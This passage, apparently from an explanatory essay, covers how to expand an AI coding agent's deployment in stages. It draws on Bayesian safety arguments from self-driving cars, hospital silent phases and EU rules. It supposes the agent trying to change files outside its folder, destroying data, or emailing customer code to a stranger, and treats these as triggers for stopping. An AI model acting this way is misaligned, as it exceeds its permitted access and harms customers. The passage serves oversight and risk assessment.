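- Given that the first stage was clean, the chance that the second will be too is 74 / 82, or about 90%.

Any other failure rate gives a better chance. A lower rate would cause less harm in the second stage, and a higher one would probably have shown up in the first. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence needed for other cases:

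| Size of next stage compared with all past use | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Past use without incident provides much of the confidence needed for a small next stage, but if the next stage is 100 times as large as all past use, nearly all of the confidence has to come from what the assessor already believed. Even an assessor with strong prior beliefs needs evidence. By ordinary statistics, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. Bishop and colleagues cite an analysis that reduces this to 69 million miles, but only for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the average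 driver.

The simplest version doesn't fit the coding agent's reversible errors, because the agent already made some in the tests. Bishop and colleagues extend it from systems that are probably faultless to ones that are probably very safe. The extension doesn't help much here, because at the rates observed in the tests, the agent has about an 8% chance of an event in each stage of 1,490 tasks. This alone uses most of the 10% that the first column allows.

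The method fits permanent data loss better, because the company can keep backups where the agent can't reach them. A backup system is simple enough to verify thoroughly, like the basic emergency braking that Bishop and colleagues use as an example for vehicles. If the company is 96% confident that the backups make permanent loss impossible, one stage without such a loss justifies another of equal size, with a 99% chance that the next stage will also have none.

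The calculation covers an amount of use, so rapid growth shortens the time it covers. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot in which five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which supports five times as much future use. If ten new vehicles then enter service every month, the fleet will use up that allowance in about ten months unless further use without a mishap extends it. Starting with three new vehicles a month and moving to ten a year later keeps at least 15.4 months remaining. An AI company gains the same kind of buffer by adding customers gradually.

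*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on self-driving cars, argues that expanding testing because past testing had no mishaps exposes the public to undue risk. It makes the same criticism of arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and of phased releases of updates, and proposes making expansion depend on the safety case instead. The objection is strongest when nobody can justify the prior confidence, because a company that wants to expand can pick 84% instead of 67%. For the coding agent, the company should be able to cite evidence for its number, such as the results of trying to reach the backups with the agent's permissions.

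### How other fields expand exposure

In a common design for early cancer trials, three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher one. After three patients without a serious side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 63%. Doctors can raise the dose anyway because they also watch for milder side effects and measure how much of the drug is in the blood. The coding agent's attempts to change files outside its folder can serve as a similar early warning.

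Regulators of self-driving cars expand permissions as well as the amount of use. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits but still let it test with safety drivers. An AI company can prepare to step back in the same way by keeping an earlier stage available, in which the system has fewer permissions or a person approves each action.

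Hospitals often start with a silent phase, in which an AI system makes predictions about real patients but doctors don't see them. Staff then compare the predictions with what happened. A silent phase can include thousands of cases without using up any of the harm budget, because the system can't affect anyone's treatment. A small group of doctors may use the system next, before the whole hospital does. The coding agent could also have a silent phase, in which it proposes changes to customers' files without making them. This would test the agent on real requests, but it wouldn't show what happens after a change, such as whether the agent notices a mistake or makes it worse.

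### When to lower the limit or start again

Some changes invalidate the original calculation even if nothing has gone wrong. Under the EU Code, a company has to update its risk report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The European Commission's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power at run time, a material change in use, and serious incidents or near misses. An incident involving another company's similar model can also count. If the company deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before the changed version reaches the market.

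After a model update, the coding agent's developer should repeat the tests and return to the limit that the new results support. It may be able to reuse some evidence from the old version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises methods that count safe use before a change as evidence, provided the assessor can justify believing that the change was an improvement. The company could replay the same tasks with both versions and compare how often each tries to change files outside its folder. It shouldn't assume that an update meant to fix a fault makes the agent safer. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may only make the failure rate go up and down.

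A new tool needs its own tests, and until they are complete, the company can keep the existing limit for tasks that don't use the tool. The company may also need a lower limit for new customers even if the agent stays the same, for example if those customers maintain well-known public projects that attract more attacks.

An event outside the tested categories is a reason to stop immediately, however much of the budget remains. Suppose the agent emails a customer's code to a stranger. The company never estimated a rate for this, so it can't tell whether one such event in 1,490 tasks was bad luck. It should withdraw the permission to send email, search past records for similar attempts and build a test based on the failure. If it can't block the behaviour, it should stop the release until the new test supports a limit.
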